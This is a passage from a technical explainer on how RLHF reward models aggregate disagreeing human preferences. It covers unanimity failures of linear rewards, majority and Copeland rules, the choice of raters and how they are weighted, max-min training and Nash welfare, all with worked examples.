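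They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It fits a separate reward function to each rater's answers, then takes the median of each weight across raters instead of the mean. A rater whose weight is already above the median cannot raise the median by exaggerating. The method also allows for uncertainty in the estimates by assuming the worst plausible case. Under additional assumptions about the available policies and the data, the possible gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons each rater labels. The developer needs many labels from each rater and must know who gave each one, whereas standard training uses anonymous datasets.

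The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how far each person is from the middle, but that distance also distinguishes strong preferences from weak ones. When 40 people prefer *A* by 5 and 60 prefer *B* by 2, the median person prefers *B* by 2, even though *A* has the higher mean utility. Adding more raters in the same proportions would not change this.

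## When does the learned reward contradict its raters?

A reward model can score one response above another even when every rater prefers the other. This cannot happen if each response has its own freely adjustable score and raters compare all pairs equally often. The scores then rank responses in the same order as the Borda count, and a response that everyone ranks above another has the higher Borda score. But a real reward model must also score responses that nobody has judged, so it computes scores from features of the text. Adjusting the score of one response then changes the scores of others.

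### One set of weights for every response

The simplest model of this kind is linear. A language model turns each response *y* into a list of numbers φ(*y*), its features, and training looks for one weight θ*ₖ* per feature:

$$r(y) = \sum_k \theta_k\,\phi_k(y)$$

This corresponds to freezing a language model and training only a final layer on top of it. Halpern and colleagues call it a convenient special case, because many developers also train the features.

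Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that linear rewards can violate unanimity. Their theorem covers any loss that is convex, never falls as the rejected response's lead over the chosen one grows, and can go below its value at a tie. The logistic loss qualifies, and so do the hinge and exponential losses. For each of them there is a population in which every rater prefers one response and the learned reward prefers the other. Missing data is not to blame, because the theorem gives the developer every rater's complete ranking. Nor is the linear form too restrictive to express what people want, since each rater's ranking comes from a linear reward of their own. (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note an incorrect value in the published proof, which can be corrected without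 losing the theorem.)

The following example is based on a construction in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026). Four responses differ in accuracy and brevity. Two raters care only about accuracy, and a third only about brevity.

| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E* | 6 | 1 | 0.86 |
| *F* | 2 | 4 | 0.37 |
| *G* | 1.1 | 6.1 | −0.02 |
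| *H* | 1 | 6 | 0 |

The raters split two to one on five of the six pairs. On the sixth, they all prefer *G* to *H* because *G* is more accurate and briefer, but the Bradley-Terry fit ranks *H* first. Its weights are −0.03 for accuracy and −0.20 for brevity, so the reward penalises two qualities that no rater dislikes. If the scores had been freely adjustable, *G* would have beaten *H* by a Borda score of 0.56 to 0.22.

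### Why the unanimous pair loses

*G* exceeds *H* by 0.1 on each feature, so its score is higher only if the sum of the two weights is greater than zero. The other comparisons push the sum toward a negative value.

In each pair drawn from *E*, *F* and *H*, two of the three raters prefer the more accurate response. The loss for a single pair is therefore lowest when the reward gap is log 2, or 0.69. All three gaps cannot be 0.69, because the gap between *E* and *H* is the sum of the other two. The best compromise puts *F* 0.47 above *H* and *E* 0.94 above *H*. Only one pair of weights produces these gaps, −0.09 for accuracy and −0.28 for brevity. These weights already place *G* below *H*, before anyone has compared the two.

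Adding *G* to the data raises the weights, but not enough to make the reward rank *G* and *H* as the raters unanimously do. If the developer forced the two to tie, the loss averaged over the raters would fall by 0.012 on that pair but rise by at least 0.017 on the other five. The pair has little influence because the features of *G* and *H* differ by only 0.1, while those of *E* and *H* differ by 5.

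Hollender and Kraiczy describe this as a finite budget. When raters disagree about a pair, training heavily penalises a large reward gap in either direction, so disagreement limits the size of the weights. Comparisons that are common, or whose features differ a lot, have the most influence on how training allocates that budget. The failure can occur even with a single rater if the developer limits the size of the weights directly. If most responses differ on a feature the rater barely cares about, training concentrates the weights on that feature, and a small difference on something the rater cares about a great deal can end up with the wrong sign.

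In the example, the mistake is harmless. With a drift penalty coefficient of 0.1, a policy that starts by writing all four responses equally often would end up writing *H* about 1.3 times as often as *G*, but would write *E* more than 5,000 times as often as either. The published proofs also rely on two responses with nearly identical features, so the reward gap in the wrong direction is small there too. The mistake would matter more if two responses with nearly identical features differed in an important way, such as one giving the wrong drug dose.

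### Larger models and better-chosen comparisons

Unanimity can still fail when the reward model is more flexible. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, using only two features and three raters. For degree *d*, their construction needs *d*(*d* + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width, given a suitable limit on the size of the parameters. In both proofs, the disputed comparisons completely determine the reward near some response, and a near-copy of that response then provides the unanimous pair.

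In these theorems, the data is chosen after the model. For any fixed list of responses with different features, a sufficiently flexible polynomial could give each one its own score, which would restore unanimity. The theorems rule out a guarantee that holds for every dataset, at least for these kinds of model, but they don't imply that a reward model with billions of parameters often makes this mistake. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that no such guarantee exists for deeper networks or for transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

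They also find that choosing the right comparisons can prevent these contradictions. Subtracting one response's features from the other's gives a vector for each comparison. If these vectors have equal lengths and point in all directions equally often, a linear reward trained on them respects every unanimous preference, including those about pairs that nobody compared. Under these conditions, the loss on a rater's judgements depends only on the size of the reward's weights and the angle between them and that rater's own weights. If the fitted reward contradicted a unanimous preference, turning its weights towards that preference would reduce their angle to every rater's weights and lower everyone's loss, so the original fit could not have minimised the total loss.

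Real comparisons are unlikely to be so balanced. In the example, five of the six trade accuracy against brevity and only one improves both. Rescaling all six arrows to the same length puts *G* back above *H*, even though their directions remain unbalanced. But Hollender and Kraiczy give a counterexample, in which the lengths vary, to show that covering all directions equally is not enough by itself. They suggest that developers check for unbalanced directions, then give some comparisons more weight or collect new ones.

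Even ideal data do not guarantee that the learned reward follows the majority. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should. If two camps want different things, a strict majority rule gives a camp everything when it has 51% of the raters and nothing when it has 49%. A developer might prefer a compromise that shifts gradually as the camps' sizes change.

### A rule that respects unanimity

Taking a majority vote on each pair before training does not solve the problem for linear rewards. Ge and colleagues show that this method reproduces the majority ranking whenever one exists and a linear reward can express it. But they also prove that any rule that builds a linear reward using only which option won each vote must sometimes contradict a unanimous preference. They construct a set of majorities that no linear reward can fully match, so the rule must reverse at least one. The rule cannot distinguish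 a 51% majority from a unanimous one, so whichever ranking it picks, some population with the same majorities unanimously holds a preference that the ranking reverses.

Their alternative is called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It uses the Copeland score, the number of other responses that a response beats by majority:

1. Consider only weights that respect every unanimous preference.
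2. Give first place to the response with the highest Copeland score that some such set of weights can put first.
3. Keep that choice fixed and fill second place in the same way, then third, until every response has a place.

In the example, the Copeland order is *E*, *F*, *G*, *H*. A reward that counts only accuracy produces this order, so the rule returns it, with *G* above *H*.

If every rater prefers one response to another, the rule ranks them the same way. It also reproduces the majority ranking whenever some weights can express it. A response that more than half the raters rank first always comes first. The winning response stays first if it moves up in a rater's ranking, which is not true of every voting rule. The rule needs only the unanimous pairs and the direction of each majority, which a developer could estimate from a sample without complete rankings.

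Small samples make unanimity hard to establish, though. If 90% of people prefer one response, three randomly chosen raters will all prefer it 73% of the time, and the rule would treat their agreement as a hard constraint. The rule also ignores the size of majorities. In the example, it adopts the accuracy raters' ranking in full and gives the third rater no influence beyond the pair everyone agrees on.

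Another limitation is the assumption that each rater's ranking fits a linear reward. Suppose the only feature is length, and every rater prefers a medium-length response to a short or long one. A linear reward can favour longer or shorter responses, but it cannot rank the medium one first. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that in such cases no weights satisfy all the unanimous preferences, so the rule returns nothing.

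They therefore add a small correction, called slack, to each response's linear score. Their first program finds the smallest total correction that makes the scores agree with every unanimous preference and with as many majority preferences as any cycles among them allow. New responses have no correction, so only the linear part is useful after training. A second program therefore also penalises each comparison that the linear part gets wrong.

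Their experiment is one of the few to measure how often a linear reward contradicts people. In each of 2,710 groups, five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. The researchers repeatedly sampled 500 groups and represented each statement by 768 features from a general-purpose text model. An ordinary linear Bradley-Terry reward reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. With the second program, the linear part reversed 0.4% and 1.7%, respectively.

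Both methods used the same features, so most of the reversals came from how the reward was fitted, not from the limits of a linear reward. But Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals among the same preferences they used for fitting, so the improvement may not carry over to new responses. A three-to-two vote is also weak evidence of what a larger population prefers, so reversing it may do no harm. The 2.2% is more troubling, though training the features along with the weights might give a different figure.

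### What finer features reveal

Features also determine which disagreements a reward model can represent at all. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide the resulting error into two parts. Let *p* be the true preference share for a pair, and let *p̃* be the average share over all pairs that have the same features as that pair. Let *L*\* be the loss from predicting every preference share exactly. For any reward *r* computed from the features,

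$$\mathcal{L}(r) - L^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big]$$

Here KL measures how far the second probability is from the first, and Δ*r* is the reward gap. The first term, the embedding loss, is the information lost when different responses have the same features. The second term, the agreement cost, is what remains because no single list of scores can match the preference shares that the features reveal.

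Their main theorem gives a lower limit for the total:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) - L^* \;\ge\; 2e + \frac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{1+2\delta}{1-2\delta}\right)^2 C_\delta$$

The quantity *e* is the average squared difference between *p* and *p̃*. *C*_δ is the probability that three randomly drawn responses, as seen through the features, form a Condorcet cycle in which every majority exceeds one half by at least δ. Each cycle is weighted by the smallest value of *p̃*(1 − *p̃*) among its three pairs. The theorem applies to rewards whose predicted shares are no more lopsided than *p̃*. If each finer set of features keeps all the information in the coarser one, *e* never increases as the features become finer. Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on *C*_δ that never decreases, because responses that used to look identical can now form cycles.

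Condorcet's three raters produce two-thirds majorities that form a cycle. If responses *A* and *C* have identical features, every preference share is 50% when averaged over pairs with the same features, so equal scores fit perfectly. The agreement cost is then zero, and the embedding loss is 0.038. If finer features separate all three responses, the embedding loss falls to zero, but the preference shares now form a cycle. Equal scores are still the best fit, and the agreement cost rises to 0.038, so the total is unchanged.

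The paper also suggests that richer features can make the overall fit worse. In experiments on artificial data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot dialogues, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the features became finer. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

That last finding is puzzling, because a reward model with finer features can ignore the extra detail. If it is fully trained and evaluated on the same comparisons, its total loss cannot be higher than with coarser features. So when an intermediate level of detail works best, the cause must be something else, such as too little data or incomplete training. The theorem doesn't predict that an intermediate level is best either, because a rising lower limit on one term doesn't mean the sum rises. In the Condorcet example, the theorem's limit falls from 0.037 to 0.012 when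 the features become finer, while the actual loss stays the same.

Separating the two terms is still useful because their remedies differ. Better features can reduce the embedding loss but cannot remove a conflict between raters. Dong and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same two sources of error.

They also ask whether repeatedly retraining the features, the reward and the policy would reach a good balance. They prove that neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles has to fall from one round to the next, and that the process stops only when every response the policy still writes has the same reward. They call this end point degenerate, but it also includes a policy that has settled on a single excellent response. Their process also omits the penalty for drifting from the starting model that real training usually includes.

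### Why training may still respect majorities

Reward learning succeeds in practice even though it can violate such basic conditions. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, explain this by the way developers collect labels. They assume that exactly one rater judges each pair of responses to a prompt, and that the reward model can give each response any score. Different raters may judge different pairs, and the labels may form cycles. They prove that, under these assumptions, standard training ranks a Condorcet winner first if there is one, and reproduces the whole majority ranking if the labels contain no cycle.

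This is consistent with the Borda theorem, even though the Borda count can reject a Condorcet winner. With one label per pair, every preference share in the data is either 0 or 1, as it is after a majority vote. The Borda count then gives the same ranking as the Copeland rule, which always puts a Condorcet winner first.

The winner in this theorem is the winner among the collected labels, which may not be the one that the population would choose. Of the 100 raters in the earlier Borda example, 55 rank the responses *A*, *B*, *C* and 45 rank them *B*, *C*, *A*, so *A* is the Condorcet winner. If a developer asks one randomly chosen rater about each pair, three kinds of dataset can result:

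| Labels collected | Probability | Response ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| *A* beats both others | 30% | *A* |
| *B* beats both others | 45% | *B* |
| The three form a cycle | 25% | None, all tie |

In every case the reward agrees with the labels, as the theorem guarantees, but the population's Condorcet winner ranks first only 30% of the time. A real reward model also learns from many similar prompts at once. If the same camps judge them all, training combines many such draws, and *B*, which has the higher Borda score, would again tend to rank higher.

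Assuming one label per pair is realistic for much preference data, including most of OpenAI's for InstructGPT. Assuming that somebody labels every pair is less realistic. Many datasets have only two responses per prompt, which makes the theorem true but trivial. OpenAI's raters did cover every pair, but by ranking all the responses at once. When one rater ranks the whole set, the Condorcet winner is that rater's favourite, so the theorem implies that training follows one person's opinion on each prompt, not a majority's. The theorem also assumes that scores can be adjusted freely, so it does not address the objection about features.

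Unanimity can fail even here. If there are only three responses and their labels form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), the fitted scores are all equal, even though the labels on each pair all agree. With one label per pair, that agreement is a single opinion, so this failure is much weaker than overruling a whole population.

Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a result of the cost of hiring more than one rater per comparison. They recommend that developers who collect several labels take a majority vote on each pair before training. This satisfies both unanimity and the majority conditions when rankings are complete and scores are freely adjustable, but unanimity can still fail with a linear reward.

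A simpler explanation for the method's success may be that raters often agree. When most people share a clear favourite, Borda and majority rule usually choose the same response.

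## Whose preferences does the reward represent?

Representativeness is how closely the preferences behind the reward match those of the population the developer wants to serve. Raters can agree with one another and still differ from that population. A reward can also be unrepresentative because the raters judged prompts unlike the ones people send, or because a single score cannot express how people disagree. Even a perfect sample of raters would not fix these last two problems.

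### Who the raters were

OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the model reflects the preferences of "a specific group of people", not human values in any broader sense. Labellers who had supplied no training data preferred the model to GPT-3 about as often as those who had, so it had learned more than a few individuals' quirks. But both groups were OpenAI's labellers, so the comparison is not evidence about the public's preferences.

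Later datasets have more raters and record who they were. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares its dataset, Community Alignment, with two older ones: the Anthropic dataset that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness, and PRISM, a 2024 collection of conversations about values.

| | Anthropic | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
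| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Labels traceable to a rater | No | Yes | Yes |

The Anthropic raters judged an average of nearly 1,500 pairs each, and outsiders cannot tell which rater gave which label. The Community Alignment raters live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and a labelling platform paid them between $28 and $90 an hour. A subset of 2,215 raters is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but Zhang and colleagues avoid calling it representative because they did not match it on education or region. The 2,582 shared prompts may be the dataset's most useful feature, because it takes several answers to the same question to estimate what share of people prefer a response. Ten answers give at least a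 rough estimate, while one gives almost no information about that share.

### What the raters saw

OpenAI took most of its prompts from the Playground, a web page for trying out its models, and left out prompts from customers' own products. About 46% of the prompts were requests to generate text, and only 8% were chat. OpenAI also accepted at most 200 prompts from each user, which stopped a few heavy users from dominating the data but made the prompts less like real traffic.

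A difference between the prompts used for labelling and the prompts users send can reverse a reward, even if the raters are typical. Suppose a reward model scores responses only by length. Raters choose the longer response 70% of the time on writing prompts, but only 20% of the time on medical prompts. If 90% of the labelled prompts are about writing, raters choose the longer response in 65% of all comparisons, so the reward favours length. If half of users' prompts are medical, the longer response would be preferred only 45% of the time, so the reward should favour shorter responses. A more flexible reward model could score the two kinds of prompt differently, but it would need enough medical labels.

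Dai and Fleisig add that developers often pick prompts by hand. If younger raters judge most of the medical prompts, their views on medicine are also treated as everyone's.

Raters are also limited to the responses they are shown. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries, to test how much their preferences vary. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four responses. For most prompts, the researchers had picked responses that leaned towards traditional or secular values, or towards security or self-expression. For example, someone struggling with a loss might want religious or secular comfort.

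People's choices varied widely within every country. Answering in English, nearly all of the 21 language models that the researchers tested leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and only 41% of people's scores lay in the region that the models covered. Each person's position on a scale rests on roughly seven choices, so part of the spread between people is due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the models offer too few options: when a model wrote four responses to a prompt, the set contained no traditional response, or no security-minded one, in 60% to 80% of cases.

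Training could not make up for the missing options. Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge relabel PRISM's responses as if every rater held one particular set of values, but fine-tuning on those labels barely changed the models. When the researchers instead asked a single model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", the fine-tuned models beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Because the same AI judge chose the labels and scored the results, this tests whether models could learn those values from the data, not whether people would like the results. The instruction also leaves the choice of values to the language model, and under the Borda count the set of options can change the winner.

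### How pooling weights people

When a developer pools labels from several groups, each group's preferences count in proportion to the labels it supplies. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, write the pooled preference share as

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_u \eta_u\, P_u(A \succ B)$$

where η*ᵤ* is group *u*'s share of the labels and *Pᵤ* is the preference share within that group.

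Suppose 10% of the labels come from people who prefer *A* by 5 units of utility, and 90% from people who prefer *B* by 0.3. The majority hardly cares and picks *B* only 57% of the time. *A*'s share of the choices is

$$0.1 \times \sigma(5) + 0.9 \times \sigma(-0.3) \approx 0.48$$

so the reward favours *B*, although *A* has the higher mean utility by 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.23. Even if the minority's members went from complete indifference to choosing *A* every time, the pooled share would rise by only five percentage points. Once the majority prefers *B* by more than 0.22, *A* loses however much is at stake for the minority.

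Chakraborty and colleagues measured the effect with two groups of users simulated by GPT-4. With equal numbers from each group, a single reward model predicted one group's choices 70% of the time. When that group was outnumbered two to one, the model's accuracy for it fell to 49%, and at ten to one it fell to 42%, which is worse than chance. Its accuracy for the other group rose from 67% to 72%.

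They also prove that the pooled reward must differ from a distinctive group's own reward, and that the difference grows as the group's share shrinks. They call the consequence for training an impossibility result. This is less damning than it sounds, because their benchmark is a model trained for that group alone. When groups want opposite things, no single model can match that benchmark for every group.

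Raters who label more items also have more influence on the reward. Suppose two full-time raters label 400 pairs each and prefer blunt answers, while eight part-timers label 50 each and prefer cautious ones. The full-timers supply 800 of the 1,200 labels, so the labels favour blunt answers by two to one, although 80% of the raters prefer cautious ones. With a drift penalty coefficient of 0.1, a policy that started out writing both kinds equally often would, after training, write blunt answers about 1,000 times as often as cautious ones.

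*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows that, under certain assumptions, a model trained on pooled labels gives each person the same average benefit as a system that answers every request by drawing a labeller at random and following that person's choice. Whoever hires the raters and assigns their work therefore determines how much each person's preferences count. The equivalence requires that utilities are weighted sums of known features, that the mix of prompts is the same in training and in use, and that the model writes each response as often as the reward predicts raters would choose it. A weak drift penalty breaks the last condition and tilts the outcome further towards the larger group.

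### Do different raters produce different models?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on the ratings of one group at a time. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 responses to prompts about gender. Each person scored five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, on a five-point scale. People who rated the same response gave different scores in 85% of cases, though this counts a 4 and a 5 as disagreement. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did.

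The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, and GPT-4o mini scored the results:

| Feedback compared | Quality | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Women's minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training. Choosing between men's and women's ratings changed toxicity by about a seventh as much. The effects were consistent across the seven models, but only one AI judge, GPT-4o mini, measured them. A model that it scores low on emotional awareness may still suit the group whose ratings trained it, because that group may understand emotional awareness differently.

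How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, averaging them by 0.229, taking a majority vote by 0.158, and keeping only unanimous items by 0.039. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information. Keeping every rating also supplies about three times as many labels as a majority vote, which could explain part of its lead. But averaging leaves one label per response, as voting does, and it lowered toxicity nearly as much as keeping every rating. These reductions in toxicity don't show that the model represents people better.

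Agreement within the groups was also modest, ranging from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gender, politics and ethnicity therefore explain only part of the disagreement, and a sample that matches the population on all three could still miss much of it.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined reward models themselves on controversial topics. The models' scores matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and sometimes rewarded harmful stereotypes. Prompting the models to favour a particular group's preferences was not enough to fix this.

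### What a single score leaves out

*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) asked three people to read 150 pairs of responses and estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The correlation between these estimates and a popular reward model's predictions was 0.80 for prompts with one right answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. One likely reason for the difference is that developers usually collect a single judgement per pair, which records a 60–40 split as a plain win. Adding judgements simulated by another language model raised the lower correlation to 0.63. The test is small and relies on three people's guesses about what others would prefer.

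Even a reward that predicts every preference share correctly does not show who disagrees with whom. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give an example in which half the population values *A*, *B* and *C* at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. The population splits evenly on every pair, so a pooled reward scores all three the same. With a separate reward for each half, a developer can see that *B* gives everyone 0.5, while *A* and *C* each give half the people 0.

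Writing *A* and *C* equally often would also give everyone 0.5 on average. *B* is better only if people prefer a reliably middling answer to an even chance of their best or worst. Zhong and colleagues avoid this question by considering only policies that always give the same response to a prompt.

### Reweighting the raters

Survey researchers correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to people from groups that it under-represents. Developers can do the same in the training loss. If rater *i* belongs to group *g* and supplied *nᵢ* labels, each of those labels gets the weight

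$$w_i = \frac{P_g}{S_g} \times \frac{1}{n_i}$$

where *P_g* is the group's share of the population and *S_g* its share of the raters. The second factor cancels the advantage of labelling more. It would cut the two full-time raters' influence from 67% to 20%.

Suppose half the population is over 50, but only 200 of 1,000 raters are, and each rater judges one pair. 60% of the younger raters and 30% of the older ones prefer *A*. Without weights, *A* wins with 54%. With weights of 0.625 for younger raters and 2.5 for older ones, *A* gets 45% and *B* wins.

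The price is a noisier result, because it now leans on fewer people. A standard approximation by the statistician Leslie Kish gives the size of the equally weighted sample that would be just as precise:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size here is 640, so weighting loses the equivalent of 360 raters. With only 20 older raters, each would need a weight of 25, and the sample of 1,000 would have an effective size of about 78. If one of those 20 changed their mind, the result would move by 2.5 percentage points. Survey researchers often cap such weights, accepting that some of the original bias will remain.

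Weighting cannot represent a group that has no raters. Five countries, two genders, five age bands and four ethnic groups make 200 combinations, so 40 contractors would leave at least 160 of them empty. Weighting also assumes that older people who label text for a living resemble other older people, and it cannot test that assumption. It gives a minority its correct share but no further protection, so the 10% who care strongly about *A* still lose if they really are 10% of the population.

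It is often better to fix the imbalance while collecting the data. Recruiting 500 raters from each age group would have avoided the loss of precision. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) turns this into a formal rule for spending a labelling budget. It estimates how much another label would improve the training data for each persona (a type of user), and divides human and AI labelling to maximise a measure of welfare across the personas.

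### Training for the worst-off group

Max-min training gives up population shares and judges a policy by the group that it serves worst. Chakraborty and colleagues define the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where *rᵤ* is the reward of group *u*. Their algorithm does not need to know who belongs to which group, only which labels came from the same person:

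1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign every rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the raters assigned to it, and repeat from step 2 until the groups settle.
4. Find the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest average score.
5. Update the policy to raise that group's score, then return to step 4.

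In a small test with GPT-2 and film reviews, 80% of the simulated raters preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Standard training produced positive reviews regardless of length, while max-min training produced positive, short reviews. This was an easy test because the two preferences are compatible.

A larger test used a seven-billion-parameter model and three pairs of user groups. GPT-4 simulated the users and judged the answers. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained model won against the original model, by the standards of the second group in each pair. The second group was the minority in the ten-to-one condition.

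| Groups | Single reward, ten to one | Single reward, equal numbers | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 45% | 52% | 60% |
| Second pair | 46% | 54% | 56% |
| Third pair | 45% | 53% | 56% |

Max-min training did best, with no measurable loss for the majority. But using equal numbers from each group alone gave roughly half to four-fifths of the improvement. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

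*MPO* (2025) shows that max-min training generalises training on a weighted sum of rewards. The algorithm in effect searches for the weights under which the policy does worst, instead of taking them from population shares.

Those weights can become extreme. Suppose 990 people value *A* at 0.9 and *B* at 0.3, while ten people value *A* at 0.2 and *B* at 0.3. Max-min training chooses *B*, which leaves the ten people 0.1 better off each than *A* would, and the other 990 people 0.6 worse off each. Mixing the responses would not help, because producing *A* any of the time would lower the worst-off group's average score.

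Measurement error makes this worse. If ten groups are equally satisfied, but each group's estimated score has a standard error of 0.1, the lowest estimate will on average be about 0.15 below the true score. The algorithm would then focus on whichever group's estimate was lowest by chance, and small groups have the noisiest estimates. Careless raters might even form their own group in steps 2 and 3, and the policy would then be trained to satisfy them. The arbitrary zero point of each group's utilities can also affect which group counts as the worst off.

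Several methods relax the rule of training only for the worst group. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) observes that this rule can harm average performance, and proposes minimising (1 − χ) times the average loss plus χ times the worst group's loss. At χ = 0 this is ordinary weighted training, and at χ = 1 only the worst group counts.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* instead maximises mean utility subject to a floor that nobody may fall below. The result is again a weighted sum, in which only people who would otherwise fall below the floor receive extra weight. The paper estimated the preferences of 2,387 Community Alignment raters and calculated how each would fare. Without floors, both maximising mean utility and pooled training left some raters worse off than picking responses at random would have. Floors prevented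 this, but raising them lowered mean utility, and a small number of people accounted for the loss. It is unclear how many of those people hold unusual views and how many have preferences that are simply hard to measure, since each person's preferences were estimated from that person's choices alone.

All these methods also depend on how the developer defines the groups. Brodkey and colleagues point out that a welfare guarantee for a whole population does not extend to its subgroups, and that real groups overlap, since a person can be young, rural and religious at once. Ten such characteristics give up to 1,024 combinations, and treating each as a separate group would leave very little data for most of them.

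### Nash welfare

Nash welfare multiplies the groups' utilities instead of adding them. Zhong and colleagues place it in a family of rules with one adjustable number, α. For *M* groups with positive average utilities *V*₁ to *V_M*,

$$W_\alpha = \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} V_m^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}$$

With α = 1, the power mean of people's utilities is the ordinary mean. As α approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is Nash welfare. As α falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest utility, which the max-min rule maximises. Lower values of α give more weight to people with lower utility.

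The three rules can each choose a different response:

| Response | First group | Second group | Mean | Nash welfare | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 10 | 1 | **5.5** | 3.2 | 1 |
| *B* | 7 | 3 | 5 | **4.6** | 3 |
| *C* | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** |

Moving from *A* to *B* reduces the first group's utility by 30% but triples the second group's, so Nash welfare rises. Moving from *B* to *C* reduces the first group's utility by 43% and raises the second group's by only a third, so Nash welfare falls. In the earlier example, with groups of 990 and 10 people, *A* has the highest Nash welfare even if the two groups count equally.

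Unlike averaging, Nash welfare also does not require the groups to share a unit of measurement. Multiplying all of one group's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the order unchanged. But the utilities do need a meaningful zero. Adding 20 to every number in the table changes no one's preferences, yet *A* then has the highest Nash welfare. Zhong and colleagues fix a constant that keeps every utility positive, and they acknowledge that another constant could change which policy wins. One possible zero is the utility each group gets when responses are picked at random, since this is a meaningful fallback for every group.

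Values near zero can dominate the result. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), which compares welfare measures for allocating resources, notes that a single person with a welfare of 0 makes both Nash welfare and the max-min score 0, whatever happens to everyone else. This is less likely with groups instead of individuals, but the result then depends on how people are grouped. If the developer split the second group in the table into two identical halves, each counting as a full group, *C* would beat *B*, with a product of 64 against 63. Weighting groups by size would prevent this but also return much of the influence to the majority. Nash welfare is a reasonable compromise when there are a few well-measured groups and an agreed zero, but preference data provide neither.

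### Which population?

The weights have to match some population, and the training data cannot determine which one. Developers could try to represent the people who use the model, the citizens of the countries where it operates, or everyone it affects. Zhong and colleagues assume that someone else has already chosen the groups, their weights and even which preferences are admissible.

Users are the easiest people to reach, and they know whether an answer helped them. But people tend to stop using a model that serves them badly, and a reward that matches the remaining users would give the developer no reason to win the others back. Users also don't bear all the consequences of an answer. If a landlord asks for a stern letter to a tenant, the letter affects the tenant, but only the landlord can rate it.

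Counting citizens equally has democratic appeal, but a model used in many countries has no single electorate. Giving the five countries in the Community Alignment dataset equal weight would make one Italian's preferences count more than 20 times as much as one Indian's. But if every person counted equally, Indians' preferences would largely determine how the model writes Italian.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) starts from everyone the system will affect. It suggests that dedicated representatives speak for small children and animals, whose preferences are hard to elicit. Since nobody can question a whole population, it proposes choosing a smaller group by representative sampling, the methods used to select citizens' assemblies, or election. People could also delegate their right to give feedback to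 someone they trust, who could delegate it in turn.

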